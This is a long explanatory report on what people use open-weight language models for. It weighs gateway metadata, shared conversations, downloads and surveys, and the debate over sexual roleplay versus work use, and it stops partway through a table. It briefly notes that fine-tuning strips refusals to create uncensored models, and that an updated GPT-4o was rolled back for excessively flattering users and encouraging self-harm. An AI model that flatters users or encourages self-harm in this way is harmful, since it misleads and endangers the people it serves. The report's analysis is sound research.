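# What people use open-weight language models for, and what that means for safety

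## Open-weight models and the records their use leaves

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, piece by piece. Training improves these continuations by adjusting the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. A WYSU radio report, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its maker's service or a licensed host.

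Journalists and developers often call open-weight models "open source", though most are less open than that term implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most makers withhold the training code and data. Some also attach licences that restrict what users may do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. These limits have little effect on what people do with the models, because someone who has the weights can do nearly everything described below without the data, and the maker has no direct way to detect a breach of the licence.

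### What a download permits

The simplest use of the files is to run them. Free programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio load the weights on a person's own computer or server. This local use works without an internet connection, and no outside company receives the requests.

Large models are hard to run at home, so people usually compress them. Makers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with eight billion parameters fills about 16 gigabytes. With every weight rounded to four bits, the model loses some quality but shrinks to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops and gaming graphics cards. The largest open models have more than a trillion parameters, and even at four bits they need over 500 gigabytes of memory, which few people have at home.

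A more skilled user can change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on extra data to alter its behaviour or to specialise it, for instance in a minority language or in drafting legal documents. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered, or trained from the start, so that it seldom refuses a request. Models learn the habit of refusing through training, so further training can undo that habit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken it. A novelist, a security researcher and a fraudster may all use the same uncensored model, so the label does not show what a user intends to do with it.

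People who compress or alter a model can publish the result on a model hub, a site for sharing model files, the main one being Hugging Face. Most users therefore never need the skill to alter a model themselves, since one competent team can remove its safeguards and thousands of people can download the result. Harmless repackaging is also widespread. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes intermediaries who compress, adapt and repost other people's models. One such group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

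Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because it does not control the downloaded copies. A model hub can delete its own copy, which probably stops many casual misusers, but anyone who saved the file can post it elsewhere. Similarly, a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

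The publisher of an open-weight model receives nothing after the download, so it can't look for abuse as a company that runs a closed model can, by checking every request it receives. Tse and colleagues suggest using patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, checks on altered versions that hubs host in public, and warnings shared between companies, but concede that these indirect signals do not close the gap. Hidden marks in a model's output might help to trace it. However, ordinary users compress, fine-tune and merge models every day, and Casper and colleagues report that these changes can make current marks undetectable.

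### Three routes to a model

Running the model on one's own machine is the first route, and the most private. It suits small models.

People who want a larger model, or who lack suitable hardware, rent computing power. They may rent a bare server from a cloud company and load the weights themselves. The cloud company then bills for machine time and need not handle the prompts. Or they may use a gateway, a service that passes requests to models run by many providers. OpenRouter, the best-known gateway, offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The customer picks a model by name and pays for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word.

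The last route is through an application, where the user may not know which model is answering. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 under its own brand without mentioning the model it was built on. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted the tool's traffic within hours and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. So a programmer who used Composer 2 that week was using an altered open-weight model, but would reasonably have told a pollster that they weren't.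 Companion and roleplay applications can be built in the same way.

### What each record counts

Researchers work from six kinds of record, none of which covers all three routes. Each kind has a different unit of analysis and different gaps.

| Record | Unit | Whom it covers | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway metadata | Requests or tokens | Customers of one gateway | Local users; companies that run their own servers |
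| Shared conversations | Conversations | People who let others publish their chats | People who want privacy; most business users |
| Leaked prompts | Prompts or servers | People whose server stands open to the internet | Everyone with a properly closed server |
| Downloads | Requests for a file | People and automated programs that fetch from a hub | Users of gateways and applications |
| Surveys | Respondents | Whoever the pollster recruits, often developers | People outside the sample; people who do not know which model they use |
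| Published altered models | Uploaded models | People who alter a model and post it | Private alterations; the people who only use the result |

Gateway metadata comes closest to a direct measure of how much the models are used. For each request, the gateway logs the time, the model, the provider and the number of tokens in and out. The metadata gives less information about what the requests concern. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the main study of this kind, was written without access to any text. It relied on topic labels that OpenRouter's software had assigned to about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who accept analysis in return for a discount.

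Researchers disagree about how well one gateway represents wider use. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative lens on large-scale use, though they note that their data exclude enterprise use, local use and closed internal systems. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided against using it because its user base is limited and its figures lean towards models that have no other paid access point. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from Mozilla.ai, adds that models under 15 billion parameters run on home graphics cards and ordinary processors, where a gateway cannot count them. The post also promotes a tool for tracking such use, but the objection is sound. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked some 1,500 leading open language models and found that those under ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads.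 Automated downloads inflate the figures for small models in particular, so this is not an estimate of their share of real use, but it does suggest that the share a gateway misses is not negligible.

By contrast, researchers can read shared conversations. WildChat, the collection they use most often, came from a free chatbot whose users agreed twice to publication. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes the first release as more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and warns that heavy users dominate it. *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the possibility that free access on these terms attracts more sensitive or disallowed tasks, though the prospect of publication might also deter embarrassing requests. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's closed GPT models, so their conversations are evidence about open-weight models only by analogy. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) is more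 directly relevant because its million conversations, between 210,479 users and 25 models, include some with the open-weight Vicuna. They were collected on a website that required no registration, and they are old for this field, dating from April to August 2023.

The way conversations are collected affects what they contain, and Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*. They took seven collections, deleted telltale markers, hid the models' replies, and trained a classifier to identify which collection a conversation came from using only the users' words. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They then matched pairs of collections on topic, task, style of follow-up and length, and accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. The collections therefore differ in ways that topic labels do not capture,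 so a researcher cannot make one representative of the general public just by reweighting its topics.

People whose prompts leak never agreed to share them, so what they wrote was not influenced by knowing that others would read it. But prompts leak only from carelessly set up servers, such as the mostly hobbyist machines that the security company UpGuard (2025) examined, so they are probably not a representative sample.

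Download counts look like the most solid record of use, but they need the most careful interpretation. Under the rule in Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for certain files counts as a download, including requests that only check whether the file exists. Software that fetches a model for nightly tests therefore adds to the total every night. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses but that a popular program downloads automatically for its own tests. To reduce this inflation, they counted only one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old from some analyses. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers from that copy, and cloud providers keep their own copies. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but find that downloads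 rise and fall with their other usage data. This supports using downloads to judge which models are popular, but downloads don't show what people use the models for.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly what they use open models for, and can reach people on all three routes. Mozilla's developer survey, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% of developers use open models. Each developer counts once, whether they send one request a week or let an automated agent send thousands. Answers also depend on what people know and what they are willing to admit, and their willingness to admit things strongly affects what they report about sexual use.

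A published altered model shows that someone cared enough about a purpose to change a model and post it. Lambert and Brand find these models through a tag in which the uploader names the parent model. They exclude versions with five or fewer downloads and versions that only repackage a model for local use, and they miss uploads without the tag. Spam still got through in June 2024 and distorted that month's figures. Counts of uncensored models use the same kind of listing, so they measure what people supply, and they count a popular upload the same as one that nearly everybody ignores. Composer 2 would not appear in such listings, because Cursor has not released its weights.

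### How the unit decides the answer

Even if one perfect log covered everybody, the answer would depend on what one counted. Suppose there are a thousand roleplayers, who write stories or conversations in which the model plays a character, and a hundred programmers. Each roleplayer sends 40 requests a day of 5,000 tokens each, and each programmer sends 200 requests a day of 25,000 tokens each. The programmers' requests are longer because a coding tool sends whole files along with the question, and the total includes both the input and the reply.

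| | Users | Requests a day | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplayers | 1,000 | 40,000 | 200 million |
| Programmers | 100 | 20,000 | 500 million |
| Roleplay's share | 91% | 67% | 29% |

Roleplay's share of use depends on what is counted. Nearly all users do it, and it accounts for two in three requests but well under a third of tokens. Somebody worried about how companion chatbots affect their users would want the share of users, and somebody planning data centres would want the share of tokens. Reporting a share of tokens as a share of people is an easy mistake to make because published figures mix units. Mozilla, for example, tracks OpenRouter's leaders by weekly requests, where DeepSeek took first place from Google on 3 August 2026, but lists that month's top ten models by tokens.

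How people access a model affects the results as much as the unit of measurement does. If the thousand roleplayers ran their models at home and the hundred programmers used a gateway, the gateway's records would show no roleplay, whatever the unit. A hub's download count might include all the roleplayers and none of the programmers.

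## Two accounts of what open models are used for

No record covers everyone who uses open-weight models, so people tend to generalize from the uses they see. Some who spend time on hobby forums see a lot of sexual roleplay and conclude that this is the models' main use. People who sell, fund or study software see programmers and scientists, and conclude that the models are working tools. The two groups disagree much more about what people use the models for than about why they choose them. Both say that people choose open models because they are private, cheap and easy to alter, which would matter as much to a hospital as to someone writing erotica.

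### The case for sexual roleplay

Sean Goedecke put this view most bluntly in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, a blog post from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. He wrote that people fine-tune small language models mainly for "erotic role-play". He thought the demand was serious, though people rarely discuss it publicly, and guessed that any small online community of people who run local models is "at least 50% perverts".

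Goedecke made these remarks as an aside while trying to explain why the new models did well on most benchmarks, or standard tests, but seemed to know little about popular culture. He guessed that OpenAI had trained them on heavily filtered text or on synthetic data, which is mostly text generated by other models. Microsoft had built its Phi models this way, and he thought they scored well on benchmarks but disappointed in practice. The researcher who led that work had since moved to OpenAI.

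Goedecke thought a company might accept such a trade for safety. An open-weight release stays associated with the company permanently, and thousands of researchers will try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. If the training data contains nothing "subversive or nasty", there is less for them to bring out. He added that OpenAI could accept a model that was weaker in practice because its main business is closed models.

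*gpt oss*, OpenAI's model card for the release, supports part of this. OpenAI trained the models with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered harmful content out of the data. But the card specifically mentions hazardous biosecurity knowledge, for which OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o. This documents a worry about weapons, so the worry about erotica is Goedecke's inference. He works on AI at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but says he has no inside knowledge and wrote only from public information.

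The claim about demand could be right even if the guess about OpenAI is wrong. The most obvious reason to believe the claim is that closed services refuse some requests. In the talk *Building OpenRouter*, the gateway's co-founder, Atallah (2025), dates the first signs of demand for other models to January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Users wanted to know what a provider's rules allowed and whether they might lose access. His main example is a detective novel in which somebody shoots a victim in chapter four, a scene OpenAI's model sometimes declined to write. He also mentions roleplay and a "big gray area" around what models would produce.

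OpenAI has since considered serving some of this demand itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), it announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT in October 2025, delayed it twice, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. People who wanted that mode still have a reason to look elsewhere. This also makes it more plausible that companies keep quiet about sexual use, since OpenAI met resistance from its own staff and investors even after announcing such a product publicly.

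Privacy is another reason. Few people want a record of their sexual fantasies on a company's server, and running a model locally avoids that. Small models may also be good enough, because the model has to stay in character and keep a scene going, but its factual errors matter little. People also want particular characters, with their own histories and ways of speaking. A prompt can supply some of that, while fine-tuning on fiction changes how the model writes throughout.

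*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to these points. It studies r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members complained about "paternalistic" filters in closed models, and one compared a model limited for safety's sake to "a dull knife that can't cut". The study found that this dislike drives the popularity of uncensored fine-tuned models, which members use for anything from horror stories to erotic roleplay. Two of the uncensored models in the sample have 8 and 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card after compression. OpusV1 is a set of models fine-tuned for story-writing and roleplay. Some members defended erotic roleplay as an outlet and as a safer alternative to conventional pornography. One woman preferred it because she found most pornography too male in its outlook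 and lacking in emotion.

So the demand exists, and the people who have it describe it plainly, but it is much less clear whether it is the main demand. Goedecke gives no count, and the best available check on his impression of hobby communities suggests that it is not. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, and one researcher then labeled comments from the most discussed threads on relevant topics. In the part of the study on openness and adoption, tinkering (building tools, experimenting, learning) received 284 labels, cost 144 and privacy 129. Roleplay received 42 and censorship 34, together about 6% of the labels.

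These figures don't measure how members use their models, because the researchers picked threads that bore on openness, adoption or development, and counted comments rather than people. Their close reading probably also gave fiction too little weight. The software found 363 posts about story-writing models and 311 about coding assistants, but the researchers selected one thread from the story-writing group and five from the coding group. Some members presumably keep quiet about sexual use, or discuss it on other forums. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that half the forum's members are erotic roleplayers. Goedecke might reply that he was describing small communities, and r/LocalLLaMA is among the largest 1% on Reddit.

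People also tend to apply his claim too broadly. He was writing about why people *fine-tune small* models, which is a much narrower activity than using open-weight models. A company that runs an unaltered Qwen model all day to sort invoices hasn't fine-tuned anything and has no reason to visit a hobby forum. Fine-tuning could therefore be mainly for erotic content even if the models are mainly used for something more routine.

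### The case for working tools

The people who see open models as tools talk mostly about ownership. In its September 2026 report, Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. Neither example is strictly a language model, but Mozilla's argument that people in such places had to own what they needed because they could not have rented it also applies to language models. When it launched the first edition in July, Mozilla urged companies to be "owners, not renters" and reported that developers' top reasons for choosing a model were cost and privacy. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward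 Openness* lists similar reasons and adds security and the ability to audit a model.

Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a capability index, at 60% of the cost. Running a model at home can be cheaper still. One r/LocalLLaMA member calculated that processing eight billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. That comparison leaves out the cost of hardware. Another member calculated that a new Apple laptop would have to run continuously for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Local use is cheap mainly for people who already own a suitable machine or have a lot of text to process.

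Control of data matters most to people who handle others' confidential information. Lee and colleagues describe a forum member who used a model in therapy and needed it to run locally to protect patients' privacy. Another member found it easier to run a model locally than to arrange the contract that US health privacy law requires before an outside company may handle patient data.

Open weights also let a business adapt a model to a specialised task. GitHub's *Open source AI is already finding its way into production* describes a company that makes software for monitoring other software. Its customers had to write searches in the company's own query language, and the company wanted to let them use ordinary English instead. General models had been trained on few examples of that language, so a consultant, Hamel Husain, built a custom system on one of Mistral's open models. The company also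 wanted to keep control of all the data without involving a third party. Husain's rule of thumb is that the narrower the task, the better open models do, because fine-tuning makes the most difference on narrow tasks.

Only the owner of a downloaded model can update it. This independence from a supplier is harder to put a value on, but people who have lost a working system feel strongly about it. One early ChatGPT user on r/LocalLLaMA complained that OpenAI's updates had broken established workflows "countless times".

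OpenAI recommended its open models in these terms. Willison, in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, quotes the company's suggestion that gpt-oss-20b is ideal for "on-device use cases, local inference, or rapid iteration without costly infrastructure". The same release, and the same kind of small local model, led Goedecke to consider erotica as a use.

### What researchers do with the weights

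The most careful evidence for the second account concerns science. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) asked what researchers do with open models that they could not do, or could barely do, with closed ones. They chose eight model families, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and searched a large collection of scholarly articles for papers that named one in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, 557 in all.

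They then set aside papers that only mentioned a model or only prompted it, meaning that the researchers sent it text and studied the replies. A closed model would have worked for that. This left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. They searched each paper for passages showing what the researchers had done with the weights, dropped any use they could not support with a quotation, and sorted the remaining uses into seven kinds.

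| Use | What researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for one task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Study its internal workings | 27% |
| Compression | Make it smaller or less precise so that it needs less memory | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in some other way, for instance to handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Widen its general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% |
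| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on different devices | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Researchers at Ohio State University, for example, fine-tuned several open models on chemistry, and one beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another group combined an open language model with a vision model to build a system that discusses photographs of skin disease. Privacy can make it awkward to send such data to an outside company.

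For comparison, Miller and colleagues found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which relied on prompting. They had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model and found eight, all of which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. During the study, OpenAI cut the service's limit on uploaded data from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. A researcher who had planned an experiment around the old limit would have had to start again or ask for an exception.

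This is good evidence that science needs open weights, but weak evidence about what most people use them for. Miller and colleagues state that they can't draw conclusions about use outside published research, and 87% of the papers they studied had at least one author at an educational institution, where people are expected to publish. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, so they don't cover the recent Chinese models. The researchers also removed papers that only prompted an open model, so the shares don't describe all research with open models.

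Miller and colleagues define "use" by technique, such as fine-tuning, and deliberately leave out the purpose. Fine-tuning a model on chemistry questions and fine-tuning one on erotic stories count as the same use under this definition. The study therefore can't contradict Goedecke's claim, which is about the purpose of fine-tuning.

### Advocates, vendors and the people they ask

Much of the remaining evidence for the second account comes from organisations with something to promote. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, though its report includes findings that hurt its case, such as developers' greater difficulty in getting open models into finished products. GitHub's article ends by inviting readers to try GitHub Models. GitHub's survey of 2,000 people on corporate software teams also did not ask specifically about language models.

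Who was surveyed matters more than Mozilla's advocacy. Mozilla's figure of 79% of developers using open models comes from a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. A person who downloads a model for private roleplay would be in the sample only if they were also a developer doing this.

The sample would include a developer who builds an erotic companion application. That developer compares prices, worries about suppliers and fine-tunes for a narrow task, just like the customer whom Mozilla and GitHub describe. Because "working tool" describes the person who chooses the model and "sexual roleplay" describes the model's output, both can be true of the same token, but counting developers will not show how often they are.

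Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter while medium-sized ones gained. Mozilla.ai argued in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that small models' share of overall use may not be falling, because a gateway like OpenRouter cannot count the models that people run at home. The post calls it "highly probable" that people use small models widely for translation, summarising and processing data on their own devices, but it offers no data to support this guess.

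### Where the accounts part

Aubakirova and colleagues classify 52% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter as roleplay. If all of it were sexual, sexual content would make up most open-model tokens on that gateway. But roleplay also includes things like fantasy adventures. OpenRouter's customer story *From College Dorm to 20 Million Rounds* describes Pax Historia, an alternate-history game with 35,000 daily players. A game like that could use a great many tokens with no sexual content. A story that starts as an adventure can also turn explicit later, so labelling a conversation as a game doesn't rule out sex. Only the text of the conversations could show how often this happens.

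Each side assumes that local use fits its own account. Mozilla.ai imagines translation and summaries, and Goedecke imagines erotica. The need for privacy is consistent with both, because it would draw both kinds of user away from hosted services. Of the 129 privacy comments that Lee and colleagues labelled, 89 were about sensitive data and 18 about the private nature of conversation. These counts somewhat favour work uses, but people are also more willing to discuss patient records than their sex lives on a public forum.

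The two sides also disagree about whether sexual demand drives the adoption of open models. Some people believe it does, as they believe pornography once did for videotape. Lee and colleagues found nine comments expressing this view, including one from a member who found erotic roleplay with a model weird but still called porn "a huge driver of innovation". For this to be true, sexual demand must have brought in users, money or tools that would otherwise have come later or not at all. A large share of today's traffic being sexual roleplay would not prove it, since roleplayers may have taken up models that others built for other reasons.

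Atallah's recollections can support either account. He starts his story with frustrated writers and roleplayers, but he gives the most credit to Alpaca, a research project with no connection to erotica. A Stanford group made Alpaca in March 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama model for less than $600, and it convinced him that there would soon be tens of thousands of specialised models.

People who agree completely about how open models are used can still disagree about what to do about safety. Suppose that most people who remove a model's refusals want erotica. One person might conclude that uncensored models are mostly harmless, and that strict controls would burden thousands of people to stop a few. Another might conclude that the effects of sexual and companion roleplay on users deserve attention first, because so many people do it. A third might ignore how common each use is, because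 one person who made a biological weapon with a model's help could do more damage than all the roleplayers together. OpenAI seems to have considered how severe the harm could be, rather than how many people might cause it, when it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, since very few users can have wanted that knowledge.

The r/LocalLLaMA members in Lee and colleagues' sample mostly saw little risk in letting people fine-tune models freely, because they thought there would be bad actors whether or not the models were available. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, so the share of tokens that goes to roleplay or programming doesn't affect it. The argument holds only if people could do as much harm without the model, which could be true of romance scams but false of biology.

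Those who see open models as tools would add that controls on release also hinder safety research, some of which requires access to the weights. For example, Miller and colleagues describe researchers in Singapore who located the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety, then edited them so that the models better resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

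## What traffic through hosted services shows

The best evidence that roleplay is the main use of open models comes from the gateway OpenRouter. In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an analysis of metadata from more than 100 trillion tokens, covering about two years of customer traffic to open and closed models. By late 2025, open models handled roughly a third of the traffic. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of those open-model tokens and programming for 15 to 20%. The rest was split among smaller categories such as translation, general questions and education.

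Whether these figures support the view that people mainly want open models for sex depends on how OpenRouter's software chose the categories and what "roleplay" includes.

### How OpenRouter labels a request

OpenRouter samples roughly 0.25% of prompts and sends up to the first 1,000 characters of each to a Google text-classification service. The service returns one or more subject headings from a fixed list, such as "/Computers & Electronics/Programming", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. OpenRouter discards any heading that scores below 0.5. It has used this process consistently only since May 2025, so the category figures cover about seven months, although the study's token counts go back much further.

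Aubakirova and colleagues then sorted Google's headings into their own broader categories. Programming includes the headings for programming and computer science. Roleplay includes role-playing games, adult content, and "creative dialogue", which they drew from the arts and entertainment headings. Literature is a separate category but also draws on arts and entertainment, so similar stories written with a model could end up in different categories. Chats with a model that plays a devoted partner might count as roleplay, as adult content (which is also roleplay), or as neither. Prompts that fit no category go into "Others", which the researchers left out of most of their analyses. The 52% is therefore probably a share of only the tokens that fit a category. If "Others" is large, roleplay's share of all tokens is lower.

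A thousand characters is about 250 tokens. The average prompt on OpenRouter had grown to more than 6,000 tokens by late 2025, so the classifier typically read about 4% of it. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, of which it read about 1%. The first 250 tokens are usually enough to recognise code, and probably enough to recognise roleplay, because a roleplay prompt tends to open with instructions to the model and a description of its character. But the opening gives little information about what happens later in the scene.

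The discount that customers get for joining the sample could bias the roleplay figure in either direction. Someone who wants to keep their roleplay private might pay full price, while a hobbyist who uses millions of tokens a month could save a lot by taking the discount. The customer may also be a company. If the developer of a chat application accepts the discount, all of the application's users presumably enter the sample together, whether or not they know it. A few large accounts could then change the figure for a whole category. In the web version of the study, Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a May 2025 spike in another measure, the use of software tools, largely to one sizable account.

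OpenRouter's customers also aren't a cross-section of everyone who uses open models. More than 80% of the gateway's tokens were in English and under 5% in simplified Chinese, so the study covers very little of what people in China do with Qwen or DeepSeek. It also leaves out companies that rent servers or buy directly from a cloud provider. Businesses with heavy, steady traffic have good reason to do this, and their absence probably makes roleplay look more common than it is. People who run models at home are missing too, and since nobody has measured what they do, it's hard to say whether their absence raises or lowers roleplay's measured share.

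### Long conversations and token counts

Roleplay uses a lot of tokens partly because chat applications have to resend the earlier conversation with every new message, since a language model keeps no memory between requests. If a roleplay has 50 exchanges of 300 tokens each, the finished text is 15,000 tokens long. But the gateway processes 300 tokens for the first exchange, 600 for the second, and so on up to 15,000 for the last, for a total of 382,500. Many applications trim old messages to reduce this total, but a few people with very long sessions can still account for a large share of the tokens.

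Coding tools do the same. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones, so roleplay's lead on open models was probably larger in requests than in tokens. By tokens, roleplay exceeded programming about three to one. If each programming request was 3.5 times as long as a roleplay request, the ratio by requests was about ten to one. This estimate is rough because the length comparison covers all models and all general-purpose prompts. Still, it suggests that roleplay didn't rank first in 2025 because usage was measured in tokens, even though the choice of unit made a large difference in the earlier example of roleplayers and programmers.

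### Roleplay on closed models

Closed models also handled much of the roleplay on OpenRouter. They processed about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025 and still processed 42% late in the year.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of roleplay's share of the gateway's traffic. If open models handled a third of all tokens, and 52% of those went to roleplay, then open-model roleplay made up about 17% of traffic. Open models accounted for 58% of all roleplay, so roleplay across all models came to about 30% of traffic, and nearly a fifth of closed-model tokens went to it. The venture investor Tunguz (2025) lists the leading uses of each company's models on OpenRouter in November 2025. Roleplay comes first for Google's models, at 25%, and second for Anthropic's, at 10%.

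Aubakirova and colleagues share the usual view that roleplay leads on open models because these often have fewer content filters and are easier to customise. That is probably true of explicit scenes. But most fantasy and detective roleplay doesn't trigger refusals, and closed models still had 70% of roleplayers' tokens as late as May 2025, so filters were probably not the main consideration for roleplayers in general.

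Price is another possible reason. The study places roleplay among the uses with high volume and low cost, at or below the median of $0.73 per million tokens. DeepSeek V3, a popular open model, cost customers about $0.39 per million tokens in practice, compared with $1.94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who resends a long story with every message will notice that difference. Across the whole gateway, however, price had little to do with usage. A model that was 10% cheaper was used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. The researchers suggest that this average combines businesses, which will pay for quality on important tasks, with hobbyists, who look for bargains. Roleplayers plausibly belong with the hobbyists, but the metadata doesn't show why anyone picked a model.

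### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile, most importantly those for Chinese models. Aubakirova and colleagues report that roleplay made up about 33% of the tokens on Chinese open models, but that roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens on DeepSeek, the largest Chinese family.

Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek models processed 14.4 trillion tokens, or 62% of the 23.3 trillion processed by the five Chinese families in the study's top ten. If two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens were roleplay, roleplay's share of the Chinese models' tokens would be 41% even if nobody used the other four families for it.

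Timing explains part of the gap. DeepSeek lost share to its rivals throughout 2025, so it made up less of the traffic in the months for which there are labels. But its share had not fallen enough to explain the whole gap. If all the other Chinese models resembled Qwen, for which Tunguz gives a roleplay share of 18% in November, DeepSeek would have to account for only about 31% of Chinese tokens to produce an overall figure of 33%. Tunguz puts DeepSeek at 40% of *all* open-model tokens late in the year, so its share of Chinese tokens must have been at least that high. Most likely, the "two thirds" includes a good deal of casual chat that the researchers did not count as roleplay elsewhere. On these numbers, strict roleplay could not have been much more than 55% of DeepSeek's traffic.

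There are other mismatches:

- The text gives non-Chinese open models 43% of roleplay tokens and closed models 42%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models. The caption of the same chart describes roleplay as roughly evenly divided between Chinese and non-Chinese open models.
- Programming and technology together make up a "combined majority" of use on Chinese open models, at 39%, which is not a majority. The caption gives 38%.
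- Programming supposedly rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by the end of the year, but consistent labels began only in May.
- Programming "consistently" accounted for 40 to 60% of Qwen's tokens, whereas Tunguz's table has it at 27% in November.

Some of these discrepancies are probably writing errors, and others may come from comparing an average over several months with the latest week. Promotions can also change a company's figures quickly. Programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens on xAI's models until late November 2025, when xAI offered a model for free through some consumer applications and roleplay, technology and academic uses all jumped. Roleplay is still the largest use of open models in 2025 despite the discrepancies, but the 52% figure is less exact than it looks, and the figures for particular countries and companies are even less reliable.

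### How much of the roleplay is sexual

The study breaks roleplay down by Google's original headings, for open and closed models together. Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were under role-playing games, 15.6% under writers' resources and 15.4% under adult content.

Multiplying the adult share by roleplay's share of open-model tokens gives a first estimate of sexual use:

0.52 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08

On this estimate, about 8% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter went to sexual roleplay, roughly half as many as went to programming. The estimate assumes that adult content made up the same proportion of roleplay on open and closed models. The proportion was probably higher on open models, because closed models refuse more adult content. Open models handled 58% of roleplay. If, at the extreme, they handled every adult-labelled token, adult content would make up 0.154 ÷ 0.58, or about 27%, of open-model roleplay,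 and about 14% of all open-model tokens. If the labels are accurate, the share was therefore somewhere around 8 to 14%.

In the PDF of their study, Aubakirova and colleagues list Google's adult heading as part of roleplay, but in the web version they list "Adult" as a separate category. Both versions report adult content as 15.4% of roleplay tokens, so roleplay must include at least some of it. If OpenRouter also counted some adult prompts outside roleplay, the 8% leaves those out.

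The bigger problem is that the classifier labels each prompt using only its first 1,000 characters. Suppose a user sets up a story about two rival knights who have to share a castle over the winter, and the first 1,000 characters describe the knights, the castle and the feud. Forty messages later, the knights are in bed together. Because the application resends the conversation from the top, the classifier receives the same opening at message 40 as at message 1, and it labels both as a role-playing game. It could do the same for hundreds of explicit messages. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this error would not shrink with a larger sample.

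Google's service might also label a prompt as adult when it contains nothing sexual, because some applications begin every prompt with an instruction that explicit content is allowed. The classifier probably misses more sexual content than it wrongly adds, since people can write a sexual scene without announcing it in the opening lines. No published figure establishes how much it misses, so it is more useful to ask how wrong the adult label would have to be to change the conclusion.

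| If this share of open-model roleplay is sexual | Sexual roleplay's share of open-model tokens | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
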